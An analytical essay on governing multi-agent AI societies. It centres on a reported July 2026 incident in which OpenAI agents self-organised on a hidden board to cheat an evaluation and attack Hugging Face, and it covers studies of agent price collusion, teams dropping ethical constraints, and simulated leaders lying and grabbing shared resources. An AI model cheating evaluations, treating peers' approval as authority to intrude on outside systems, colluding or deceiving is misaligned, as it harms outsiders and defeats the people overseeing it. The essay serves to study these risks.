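# Governing lasting societies of AI agents before they gain unchecked power

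## What agent societies are and what it means to govern them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. An agent restocking a hotel kitchen, for instance, searches catalogues, compares prices, places an order and follows up on the delivery. An agent society is a group of agents that interact repeatedly and influence one another's actions. Governing one means deciding who may join, what each member may do, what happens when a member breaks a rule, and who can change the rules or shut the society down. Computer scientists have worked on parts of this problem since the 1990s, borrowing much of their thinking from economists and political scientists who study how people run markets and share resources.

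Suppose a hotel chain, a hospital group and a school caterer each hand their purchasing to an agent. The three agents buy from suppliers' agents on a shared marketplace, which keeps a common record of listings, past prices, late deliveries and banned traders. Each firm is its agent's principal, the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that is accountable for it. The company that runs the marketplace's computers and software is the operator. The marketplace is a digital institution, a set of roles, rules and records, held in software, that continues when individual agents leave. Frey, Keegan and Krafft (2019), in *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions*, use the term more widely for any institution whose rules are at least partly encoded in or enforced by software, including social media platforms and cryptocurrencies.

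Power, in this setting, is the ability to decide what others can do by controlling resources, rules, information or access. Most of it is ordinary. The operator decides the order in which listings appear, and a supplier with the last stock of surgical gloves decides who gets them. Power becomes unchecked when no one else can inspect, refuse, reverse or remove it in time to prevent serious harm. Suppose the operator quietly changes the ranking to favour a supplier it owns. If the hospital group can see the change and take its orders elsewhere the next morning, it can check the operator's power. But if the hospital group closed its purchasing office two years ago, and the only record of which suppliers are reliable is on the operator's computers, it could complain and still run out of gloves before it finds another supplier.

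### What stays when the agents leave

The parts of an agent society last for different lengths of time. A running agent may exist for ten minutes and stop when its order is done. The model behind it, a trained network that many agents run on at once, may be used for a year before its developer retires it. The record of late deliveries lasts as long as someone stores it, and the role of "registered buyer" can outlast all of these. If the three firms switched off every purchasing agent on Friday and started new ones on Monday, on another developer's model, the new agents would face the same bans, price history and rules.

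Researchers noticed this long before language models. In 2012, *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, set out a formal model of "electronic institutions", using a Spanish fish market as the example. Buyers register, sellers deliver fish, an auction takes place, and money changes hands. Each of these "scenes" has its own protocol for who may say what. The protocols refer to roles, never to particular agents, because many auctions may run at once and agents may enter or leave at any time. An agent's actions in a scene also affect the institution, even if the agent does not remember them afterwards.

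Removing an agent does not undo what it did. If a faulty agent gets an honest supplier banned, the supplier stays banned after the agent is removed. Shared records can also come back after someone deletes them. Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI cleared its agents' hidden message board without having detected it, and the agents eventually re-established it. Good rules can persist too. A spending limit attached to the buyer's role still applies when new agents take over that role.

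### One agent, the group, and the people who run it

Power in an agent society can be held in three places, and a remedy for one may not affect the others. The first is a single agent, which may have a large budget or a password that gives it too much access. In principle, this is fairly simple to fix, because the agent's principal or the operator can cut its permissions.

A group can hold power that none of its members has. The AI developer Anthropic tested this with a pricing game in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Between three and eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In this type of game, called Bertrand competition, customers go to the cheapest seller, so undercutting should push prices down towards cost. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once and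 had agreed explicit price floors by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings board. In the marketplace, the hospital group would pay more for gloves although no supplier's agent could have raised the price alone, and switching off one of those agents would probably change little.

Governance also has to cover the humans who operate the system. Frey and colleagues give two reasons why software widens the gap between a platform's owners and its users. Code applies rules more rigidly and precisely than any human official could, and few people can write it, so a small and rather uniform group makes the rules for everyone else. An operator with full control of the marketplace could abuse its position without any agents misbehaving, and obedient agents would serve it better than misbehaving ones.

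### From electronic institutions to institutional alignment

In *Auctions and Multi-agent Systems*, Noriega and Sierra (1999) described a virtual auction house where software agents mediated between customers and vendors, who could be people or software. A few years later, in *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions*, Arcos, Esteva and colleagues offered engineers tools for building such institutions. They understood electronic institutions as the rules of the game in agent societies, which define what agents may and may not do, and under what circumstances.

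The other root is the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for research on how communities manage common resources. Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules. In the marketplace, the first level governs daily action, such as by requiring suppliers to deliver within five days. The second governs how those rules change, such as by letting a majority of member firms alter the deadline. The third governs the second by setting who counts as a member firm and what a majority may decide. Frey and colleagues complain that designers of online platforms mostly neglect this third level, so the owner decides by default who may change the rules. Software can represent all three levels. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, credits Pitt and colleagues with building Ostrom's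 hierarchy into electronic institutions in 2012.

"Constitution" here refers to the top level, the highest rules of an institution, which are harder to change than the rules made under them. Anthropic uses the same word for the written principles on which it trains its Claude models. Ghoroghi rightly distinguishes the two, since a training document shapes the dispositions of one model, while a society's constitution binds every agent that enters, regardless of who built it or how it is inclined to act.

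Language models made this fairly quiet specialty urgent. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, sorts agent economies along two scales. The first is origin. An economy is intentional if someone designs it for a purpose, and emergent if it grows out of many firms adopting agents. The second is permeability, the extent to which events inside the agent economy and events outside it affect each other. If the three firms just send their agents to ordinary shopping sites, the result is emergent and fully permeable, which Tomašev and colleagues treat as equivalent to agents taking part in the human economy. A trade association might instead build a closed test market with play money, which would be intentional and nearly impermeable. A designed market whose agents pay in a special currency, with limits on exchanging it for real money,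 falls between the two. Some separation could also arise by accident, if people and agents find it awkward to trade with each other.

Separating the agent economy from the human one would help keep failures in the first from spreading to the second. Tomašev and colleagues point to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers attribute to automated trading programs reacting to one another faster than people could step in. Separation would contain such an event, but complete separation would make the agent economy useless, since people could not use what it produced. Tomašev and colleagues expect that without deliberate effort, the world will end up with an emergent, permeable agent economy. They call permeability a "critical and controllable design variable" but also grant that no single actor controls it, because it depends on what everyone else connects. Both claims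 can hold only if the firms involved can agree on limits, and the second gives some reason to doubt that they will.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make a broader proposal, which they call "institutional alignment". Developers usually align a model, or make it act as people intend, through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes it towards the answers they prefer. Evans and colleagues liken this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can scale to billions of agents. Human societies rely on courtrooms, markets and bureaucracies more than on individual virtue, and a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. In their view, agent societies need similar roles, including AI systems in government that audit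 AI systems in companies, and vice versa.

The essay has no experiment behind it, and its courtroom comparison is a little too simple. Courts do care who fills a role, and a judge with a stake in the case has to step aside. Agents add another difficulty because those running on the same model can act alike. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents that ran on the same model and started at the same moment gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. A trader, an auditor and a judge running on one model might well share a blind spot despite their different roles.

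Other recent proposals are more detailed. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose shifting safety guarantees from training to rules that operate while agents run. These rules are written in a governance graph, a machine-readable map of permitted moves and sanctions. Ghoroghi welcomes this revival but thinks that the newcomers have rebuilt the old theory without its hardest results. One of these results limits what the marketplace's rules can achieve, however clever the agents are. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know privately what the goods are worth to them, no trading rule can in general guarantee three things at once: that they strike every worthwhile deal, that neither expects to lose by taking part, and that no outsider has to subsidise the trade.

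### Whether well-aligned agents would make this unnecessary

Governing agent societies costs money and slows things down, so it needs a justification. Perhaps it would be enough for each firm to make sure that its own agent is well aligned.

One difficulty is that the firms want different things. Tomašev and colleagues observe that aligning an agent in isolation stops being realistic once it meets agents acting for other people. If the hospital group and the school caterer both need the last pallet of gloves, their agents will both bid for it, and even perfect loyalty does not determine who should get it.

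Dividing work among agents can also make them overlook constraints that a single agent would keep in view. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve business tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, sometimes as a single agent and sometimes as a team. Ten of the tasks came from real enforcement actions by US federal agencies. One of these, based on the lender Countrywide's discrimination among borrowers, asked for a plan to raise a regional bank's profits. The teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics, which the researchers measured mainly by adherence to Anthropic's published principles. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.72 for the single agents' proposals. The transcripts suggest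 that the teams did worse because a manager agent split up the task, and the agents with narrow pieces, such as financial projections, dropped any constraint that their instructions did not spell out. When an agent with a wider role raised an ethical concern, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites this experiment among others to argue that alignment fails to carry over from members to groups, but concedes that none of the studies shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they met. This leaves room for the opposing view that most of these group failures are ordinary alignment failures with more participants. A supplier's agent that fixes prices is not serving a principal who wants to obey competition law. An aligned agent would refuse, or at least tell its principal what the other agents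 were doing. And if agents keep making bad bargains with one another, principals could ask aligned agents to design better ones.

Shen and colleagues themselves supply the best evidence for this view. They repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had evaluated specifically for safety in agentic work, and the ethics penalty for working as a team mostly disappeared in two of three settings. It fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy tasks, and from 0.154 to 0.007 in a task about which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In the third setting, a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation, the newer model improved single agents and teams by the same amount, so the penalty stayed at 0.142. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and the remaining penalty may be smaller with them.

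I̶t would be a mistake to wave this result away.

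## How 1,200 AI agents organised themselves in July 2026

Researchers assembled the teams in those experiments, but in July 2026 about 1,200 agents at OpenAI organised themselves, although each was supposed to be working alone. They were trying to cheat an evaluation, and about 700 of them went on to attack an outside company, Hugging Face. In under five days, they went from one agent's request for help to a shared message board with names, mailboxes, job assignments, rules about who could change shared tools, and signed orders.

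The fullest account of how the agents organised themselves is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board with over 70,000 messages and files. To check how complete these records were, they drew 100 messages at random and were able to match nearly all of them to a likely author among the agents.

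Three people could not read that much in six days, so they handed most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Sol had also run about 5% of the agents under investigation, while an unreleased research model had run nearly all the rest. Sol made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. METR warns that Sol may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The investigators also searched for team structures but had no time to read much of what they found. Sol's bias probably affects the anecdotes more than the counts, because a message's signature is either valid or not, while an account of why one agent obeyed another depends on what Sol extracted from a very long transcript.

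### From names to signed messages

Most agents took a name from the task they had been given. The founder of the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. METR at first doubted that each name belonged to a single agent, but concluded that it usually did after tracing messages to the agents that wrote them. On the evening of July 8, after deciding that its task was impossible, the founder posted a short request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Other agents had set up a board about five hours before the founder's, but it never caught on.

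The messages soon began to follow recognisable formats. Labels at the front marked them as questions, offers, answers or urgent alerts, and many messages named a sender, an addressee and a place to reply. By July 13 the agents had posted about 19,000 questions and requests and about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas. Only about 3,800 messages dealt with coordination, such as claiming a job or telling others to stop.

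Mailboxes took longer to develop. An agent made the first clear one on the evening of July 9, but no one ever wrote to it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, found the board too crowded to search and introduced "a new convention", an inbox under its own name. A few minutes later it tried to reply to a neighbour's inbox, but the neighbour didn't have one. The neighbour adopted the convention about five hours after that. Later still, another agent looked in someone else's inbox and copied the idea, and its own inbox eventually held 124 entries.

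Task assignments grew out of a handover. On the morning of July 9, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder, but it could use much more computing before it had to stop. The founder sent it a file of notes and left the research to it. The new agent took the name PHASEONE with a different ending (OpenAI redacted the ending, so METR writes PHASEONE[big]) and in its reasoning called the founder its predecessor. It reasoned that it should build a way to delegate and "not own everything", then sent out hundreds of assignments. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others.

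The agents needed a rule about who could change shared tools, so they named owners. METR describes a team that kept a shared file that only agent B was supposed to write. The file disappeared and B did not respond. A teammate, D, had a spare copy, but hesitated over whether breaking the single-writer rule was worse than leaving the file missing. D looked for a precedent and found that agent C had once waited for a while in a similar situation before stepping in. D then announced a countdown, heard no objection and replaced the file. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over. The team seems to have had no rule for absent owners until D based one on the earlier case.

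D's countdown relied on a small set of notices in general use among the agents. HOLD asked others to leave something alone, GO cleared a plan, and VETO blocked one. These notices did not always work well. One agent announced a fairly high-stakes step, wrote that it would proceed unless another agent vetoed it, and allowed about 40 seconds for replies. It then went ahead, noting that there had been no veto. This was a check in form only, because the other agents had their own work to do and hardly any could have seen the proposal in that time, let alone thought about it. The proposer also set the length of the window, so the agent that a veto was meant to restrain decided whether anyone had time to use one.

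Agents adopted digital signatures last. On the morning of July 13, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name, which the board let anyone do, and set off an action nobody wanted. An agent called CDA23 then announced that future GO notices would need a digital signature. To sign messages, an agent keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one, which others can use to check that the holder of the secret key wrote a given message. Nineteen agents published keys that day and sent 429 signed messages between them. At least one agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature. Even a valid signature showed only that the same key-holder had written two messages. An identity system would also have to show which person or company answered for that agent.

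By then most of the agents had stopped. A large share stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 UTC on July 12, probably because an outside process killed them. They included all eleven that Sol had ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. The remaining agents added signatures to a system of names and notices that other agents had largely created. After July 13 a later set of agents rediscovered the board, adopted the signing method and sent many more signed messages. METR did not study this later group, which fell outside the dates OpenAI had set. The board had become a rough kind of digital institution, since its records and at least one of its rules outlasted the agents that made them.

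The habit of building boards may also have persisted through training. OpenAI traces its agents' note-leaving back to May 12, when one of them asked any agent that had a missing file to upload it. OpenAI wiped an earlier board on July 6, two days before the founder's first message, but it reports that the research model had been in training while agents were using the earlier boards. If the model learned then to look for other agents and write to them, it would have kept the habit even after the board's records were deleted. METR's investigation did not cover training, so this is only a guess.

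### Did a ruler emerge?

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a short summary of the METR report that the founder's successor orchestrated "a significant fraction" of the cheating research. Others described its role less cautiously. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* (2026), by researchers who run long-lived groups of agents, says that OpenAI's agents "self-organized around a leader". Rao, in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, an essay written with AI assistance, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likened the founder to Philip of Macedon and the successor to Alexander.

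The numbers fit Greenblatt's wording best. METR estimates that the successor sent about 20% of all assignments at its peak on July 9, about 5% by July 11, and about 10% over the periods when it was active. These shares are rough because they compare two different ways of counting assignments. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received at least one assignment that traced back to the successor. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly a half.

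The attack on Hugging Face is the strongest evidence against the view that one agent ruled the group. It was the largest thing the group did, and the successor did not lead it. The founder had prompted the search that led to the attack, an agent called 38148c made the early discoveries, and JAN183411 and LILY were among those that handed out roles. The successor contributed some assignments and seemed to lose interest when they produced nothing it could use. Sol also sorted the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 mentioned hoping to learn how the evaluation scored them. METR had no time to check these labels closely, but such a wide gap suggests that most agents joined because the attack looked useful and few were following orders.

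The fall in share from 20% to 5% is also hard to reconcile with simple preferential attachment, in which the agents with the most connections attract the most new ones. METR attributes the fall partly to the successor's reduced activity and partly to the rise of other coordinators.

The agents were not equals, though. Long-lived agents recruited agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably end their runs or fail their tasks, so that the rest could learn something. One recruit agreed in advance, reasoning "We should obey collective", but then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent told it that the result would "save hundreds" and asked it to honour its commitment, and the recruit appears to have gone ahead. A different agent dropped its risky experiment minutes before it was due, after deciding that the risk to its task outweighed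 what the others would learn. METR describes no penalty for that.

Nobody could force the reluctant recruit, but it was under pressure from a promise it had made and from an idea of "the collective" that recurred in messages on the board. Such pressure makes it harder to govern a group by finding its leader and switching it off. Activity fell sharply after the chief coordinators stopped on July 12, but the fall is poor evidence of whether they mattered more than the assignment figures imply. Many ordinary members stopped at the same moment, and the attack had turned up little that helped anyone cheat.

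### What the rules left out

Almost all of these rules governed how the agents treated one another. They covered who could write to a shared file, how long to wait for an absent owner, and how to prove that an order was genuine. Neither Hugging Face nor the people at OpenAI who had set the tasks had any standing on the board.

The agents often recognised that the attack lay outside their assignment. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another found a way into a company's cloud computing account and reasoned that it was free to look around, because no HOLD applied and the board had not prohibited it. The agents had invented HOLD to avoid interfering with one another's work, but this one treated its absence as permission to enter someone else's account. Rao retells a similar case from OpenAI's report, in which an agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face would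 be unauthorised harm, then changed course when another agent posted a GO. The second agent had no more right to authorise the attack than the first.

In at least one case, a veto did protect an outsider. An agent that had found a way to send email considered writing to the owner of a private dataset, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Agent 38148c vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. But 38148c's own discoveries had helped to open the attack, and no rule had required anyone to ask.

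The board also had no appeals process and no independent judge. An agent with a grievance could only complain to the agents it was working with. One agent found that someone had changed a shared file despite its HOLD. It concluded that the culprit was reckless or malicious, and decided to change the file back and post a VETO, so it was judging and enforcing its own complaint. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. According to *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, OpenAI had given the agents no way to contact its researchers.

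*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that agents have no "social fabric" yet, meaning the norms, reputation and law that give people reasons for restraint. The July agents are a partial counterexample, because they had norms and often kept them, even though there was no sanction for breaking them. However, those norms did very little for anyone outside the group.

The agents could do without sanctions partly because they had little to fight over. Nearly all of them ran on one model and had the same kind of task, and METR noticed no free-riding, where a member takes from the common effort and gives nothing back. The purchasing agents of a hotel chain and a hospital group would have more to fight over. If one placed a HOLD on the last pallet of surgical gloves and the other respected it, the second agent would go without the gloves, and its principal would want to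 know why it had stood aside.

### How much one incident can support

On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to the terms on which METR worked. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to only seven questions, and could redact anything not already public. It had also locked away the main model, so the investigators could not rerun the agents under different conditions to see what made them cooperate. METR replies to some of this in its report. It took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and it says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. It also admits that it did not want to deter other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of its editing decisions. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months in a proposal covered by The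 Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). OpenAI's own report is little help as a cross-check because it quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning, as *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* (2026) complains.

Those readers' most telling objection about self-organisation is that the July agents may not have built their organisation from nothing. METR saw one transcript from before the wipe on July 6. In it, an agent that had found an earlier board on June 26 was already discussing instructions from another agent that it described as coordinating. METR could examine almost none of the evidence on how the first organisation began.

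Others doubt that there was much organisation to explain. According to Rao, the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf holds that OpenAI ran very persistent agents, with reduced safeguards, on badly isolated and poorly monitored systems, and that talk of "rogue" agents obscures this. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objects to describing the agents as excited or frustrated. Both have a point, and better isolation might well have prevented the whole episode. But the agents were still organised. They divided up the work, and D waited before replacing the file because it had an owner. Anyone trying to govern such a group would need to know that, whatever "owner" meant to D, if anything.

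Cotra (2026), who was also one of the investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra compares the incident with AI models' cheating six months earlier and feels that it went more than halfway from that cheating to an AI takeover. The scale and the cooperation do support some alarm, but this group was far from holding power that nobody could take back. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13, after whatever happened on July 12 had already stopped most of them. People could also have acted sooner. OpenAI records that its staff traced suspicious activity to an agents' message board on June 27, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

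The setting was also unusual. The evaluation's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of its tasks were probably impossible, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the agents spent far more time on the board discussing the hardest tasks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and one of its researchers told METR that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases.

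The AI Village is a loose comparison. Its researchers run 27 agents, each on a different model, with a group chat and an email address for reaching the people in charge. Some of these agents also appoint themselves leader, divide up work and write guides for future agents. But none resorted to desperate measures when the researchers set them goals they could not reach, such as reducing global poverty, and the researchers have not seen them put the group's interests ahead of their assigned goals. The researchers suspect, but have not tested, that this is because nobody rewards or selects these agents for success.

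## How power concentrates among agents

No single agent ruled the July group, but a few had far more influence than the rest. A society that runs for years could become much more unequal, even if no agent seeks power. On the purchasing marketplace, a supplier with good early reviews gets more orders, which bring in more reviews. A rich firm can pay for things that make it richer. The operator sees every bid before anyone else. A buyer whose agent runs on a stronger model may negotiate better. Researchers have tested versions of all four advantages, mostly in simulations, and the results are mixed, so we can't assume that every early lead becomes lasting control.

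### Early attention

Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, looked for preferential attachment in teams of agents solving problems together. An agent in such a team reads what the others have written and picks one item to build on, perhaps by correcting it, disputing it or passing part of it to another agent. In their model, the chance of picking item i is

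P(i) = xᵢ^β ÷ (x₁^β + x₂^β + … + xₙ^β)

where x is an item's past activity, meaning how often agents have already built on it, and β sets how much past activity counts.

Suppose three items have activities of 8, 1 and 1. At β = 0, past activity makes no difference, and the leading item gets 33% of the picks. At β = 1, picks are proportional to activity, so it gets 8 out of 10, or 80%. At β = 2, the activities are squared, so it gets 64 out of 66, or 97%.

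β also determines what happens to a lead over time. At β = 1, an item with 80% of past activity attracts 80% of new activity, so on average it keeps its share. Above 1 its share grows until it has nearly everything, and below 1 its share shrinks. The values that Venkatesh and Cui measured were far below 1, between 0.07 and 0.16 depending on the model. At 0.16 the leading item in the example would get 41% of new picks, which is more than an even third but only about half of what it would need to keep its lead.

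So preferential attachment was present in these teams, but it looks too weak to produce a runaway winner by itself. Venkatesh and Cui nevertheless call it a core mechanism behind the "intellectual elites" in their title, because the top agents did a larger share of the work in conditions with a higher β (a correlation of 0.97). But a team's layout could raise both β and the top agents' share.

In the experiment, teams of 8 to 512 agents worked on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks under seven layouts for who could talk to whom. About 98,000 runs produced over 1.5 million interactions. Every agent in the main runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, and Venkatesh and Cui checked the pattern on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. All four models are weak by current standards. Teams using the more capable ones were more concentrated, with the top tenth's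 share rising from 14% to 25%, but four old models provide little evidence of what new ones would do.

Work became more concentrated as teams grew. Averaged over all conditions, the busiest tenth of active agents did 17% of the work in teams of eight and 29% in teams of 512. In the largest teams, their share reached up to about a third, 24 percentage points more than an even split would give them.

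The agents also merged their work less often as teams and chains of work grew. Small teams with short chains made about 21 merges for every 100 steps that opened or extended a line of work, while the 512-agent teams made 7 in their longest chains. Venkatesh and Cui think the unresolved work then piles up on the agents already doing the most. They tested a fix that made agents stop and merge whenever the backlog passed a threshold. The top agents' share of the work fell, and success rates rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the task and layout.

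An agent can do a large share of the work without having power over others. The top agents in these teams wrote more, but they held no special permissions, and each run ended after 20 steps. A very busy agent might even be handling everyone's disputes without deciding any of them. The July coordinator came closer to power, since other agents carried out its assignments, but it lost most of its share of the work within two days.

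Attention among agents can be far more concentrated than activity. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the top 1% of accounts received 97% of all upvotes, while posting was much more evenly spread, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). Those accounts may have been lucky early on or posted better material, and upvote counts alone are not enough to tell which. Better evidence exists for human users: *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Muchnik and colleagues in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. Because the upvotes were assigned at random, differences in quality cannot explain the effect. A similar experiment on agents would be cheap to run and would test whether early luck matters for them too.

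### Roles with access that others lack

The layout of a team strongly affected how evenly its agents shared the work. In a star, where everything passes through a hub, the top tenth of GPT-4o-mini agents did 32% of the work. In a chain, where each agent deals only with its neighbours, they did 17%. Work can also become concentrated without a hub. The top tenth did 32% in teams where everyone could talk to everyone else, since agents who can all see everything can all work on the same item.

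A hub in those teams could not take anything from the other agents. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent that ability. Borah's simulation, SovSIM, adapts a laboratory experiment that Elinor Ostrom ran on human volunteers with James Cox and James Walker. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round they take money out in multiples of $3, and whatever is left doubles, up to a ceiling of $120:

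next pool = min(120, 2 × (pool − total taken))

If less than $12 is left, the pool drops to zero and the game ends. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains. As a group, the four would do best by taking nothing, earning $30 each per round. But an agent gains 33 cents and loses only 25 for each dollar it takes, so each has a small reason to take more.

Borah ran four versions of the game:

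- Four "citizens" choose at the same time, and each can take up to $30.
- Three "workers" choose first. A "boss" sees what they took and then takes up to $30.
- Three "peasants" choose first. A "king" sees what they took and can then take everything that is left.
- The king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and can lie about it.

Suppose the pool holds $120 and three subordinates take $15 each, leaving $75. If the leader also takes $15, the remaining $60 doubles back to $120, and all four agents earn $20. If the leader takes $66 instead, only $9 remains and the pool collapses. The leader earns $24.25 and the others earn $7.25 each. Only a king can take that much. A boss can take at most $30, which would leave $45 to double to $90 for the next round.

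The king in this example gains $4.25 and costs the other three a total of $38.25. It also gives up all later rounds, which in the first round means eleven more at about $20 each. A king that planned ahead would therefore hold back until the last round, whether or not it cared about the peasants. Most of the models did not do this. Borah tested eleven models, and the table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds for the six covered in most detail. Each model had five runs of each game.

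| Model | Citizens | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As a boss, GPT-5 took more than its fair share in every round, but the pool survived every run because the boss could never take more than $30 and the workers mostly restrained themselves. With a king, the pool never survived and lasted 3.8 rounds on average.

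Borah mostly attributes this to the king's greed, since pools ran out sooner in models whose leaders took more. Some of the damage also came from what subordinates expected the king might do. GPT-5's agents took more than their share about 8% of the time as workers under a boss, but about 64% of the time as peasants under a king. Borah describes the peasants' reasoning as defeatist, in that they saw little point in saving money that the king could take.

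Borah replaced the titles "king" and "peasant" with neutral names such as "Agent D" in tests of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the results barely changed. This suggests the agents were not just acting out roles from stories in their training data. GPT-4o-mini also answered every question correctly in a quiz about how much an agent could safely take, yet its kings emptied the pool in the first round, so the problem was not simply a failure to understand the game. Borah's comparison with people is less reliable. It reports that human kings took $18.16 on average but that peasants left only $13.41 for them to take, so at least one of those figures must be wrong or mislabelled.

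When kings could announce the size of the pool, they gave a false figure in 94% of rounds. Most of them understated it, which encouraged the peasants to take less and left more for the king. Lying had no clear effect on how long the pool lasted, but it made the payoffs more unequal. The marketplace operator is in a similar position if it alone knows how many gloves are in stock. It could report a shortage so that the hospital group cuts its order, then sell the gloves this frees up to a firm it prefers.

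### Better bargainers

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal bargaining with real goods. For a week in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each of whom had $100 to spend. The agents wrote the listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the version whose deals were binding, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

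Anthropic ran three more versions of the market alongside this one. In two of the four, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 for the same bicycle when Haiku did.

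These effects are statistically significant, but not overwhelmingly (p = 0.030 for sellers and 0.015 for buyers), and the participants were volunteers from a single company. Opus had no clear advantage on some measures. For example, an item it listed was about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference could be due to chance.

The employees with Haiku, the weaker model, did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06, and those with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, which is also consistent with chance. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, points out that the employees could see only the deal they got, not the one they might have got.

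Losing a few dollars on a bicycle gives others little power over the loser. The bigger problem is that nobody noticed the loss, because people who do not know they are losing have no reason to switch agents or complain. Telling the agent to bargain harder would not have helped much, since employees who asked for aggressive bargaining did no better after Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices.

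People with no agent may be even worse off. Baronchelli cites work by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants chose between comparable products and papers. The assistants favoured those described in AI-written prose more than human judges did. A small supplier that wrote its own glove listings might lose orders to one that had a model write them.

### Whether wealth compounds

A trader that bargains better makes more money, which it can spend on access to a better model. Based on Project Deal's averages, a trader that used Opus to buy and resell an item would end up about $5 ahead of one that used Haiku. If it spent that money on an even stronger agent, its lead would grow. Anthropic asks whether such advantages will compound existing inequalities, but the market ran for only one week, which is too short to tell.

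One study that tracked wealth over a longer period found, by contrast, that money almost stopped circulating. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes 100 agents in charge of a simulated town, based on a district of Pokhara in Nepal, for up to 26 simulated weeks. The agents earned wages, ran businesses and set prices. When the researchers gave 20 agents 5,000 rupees each, 96.7% of the money was still unspent 311 time steps later. Over two simulated weeks, the distribution of wealth hardly changed.

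The rich agents in that town stayed rich but did not use their money to get further ahead. Wealth compounds only if an agent spends it on something that brings in more, and these agents hardly spent at all. This may reflect the models used more than how agent economies work, since swapping in a different model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured.

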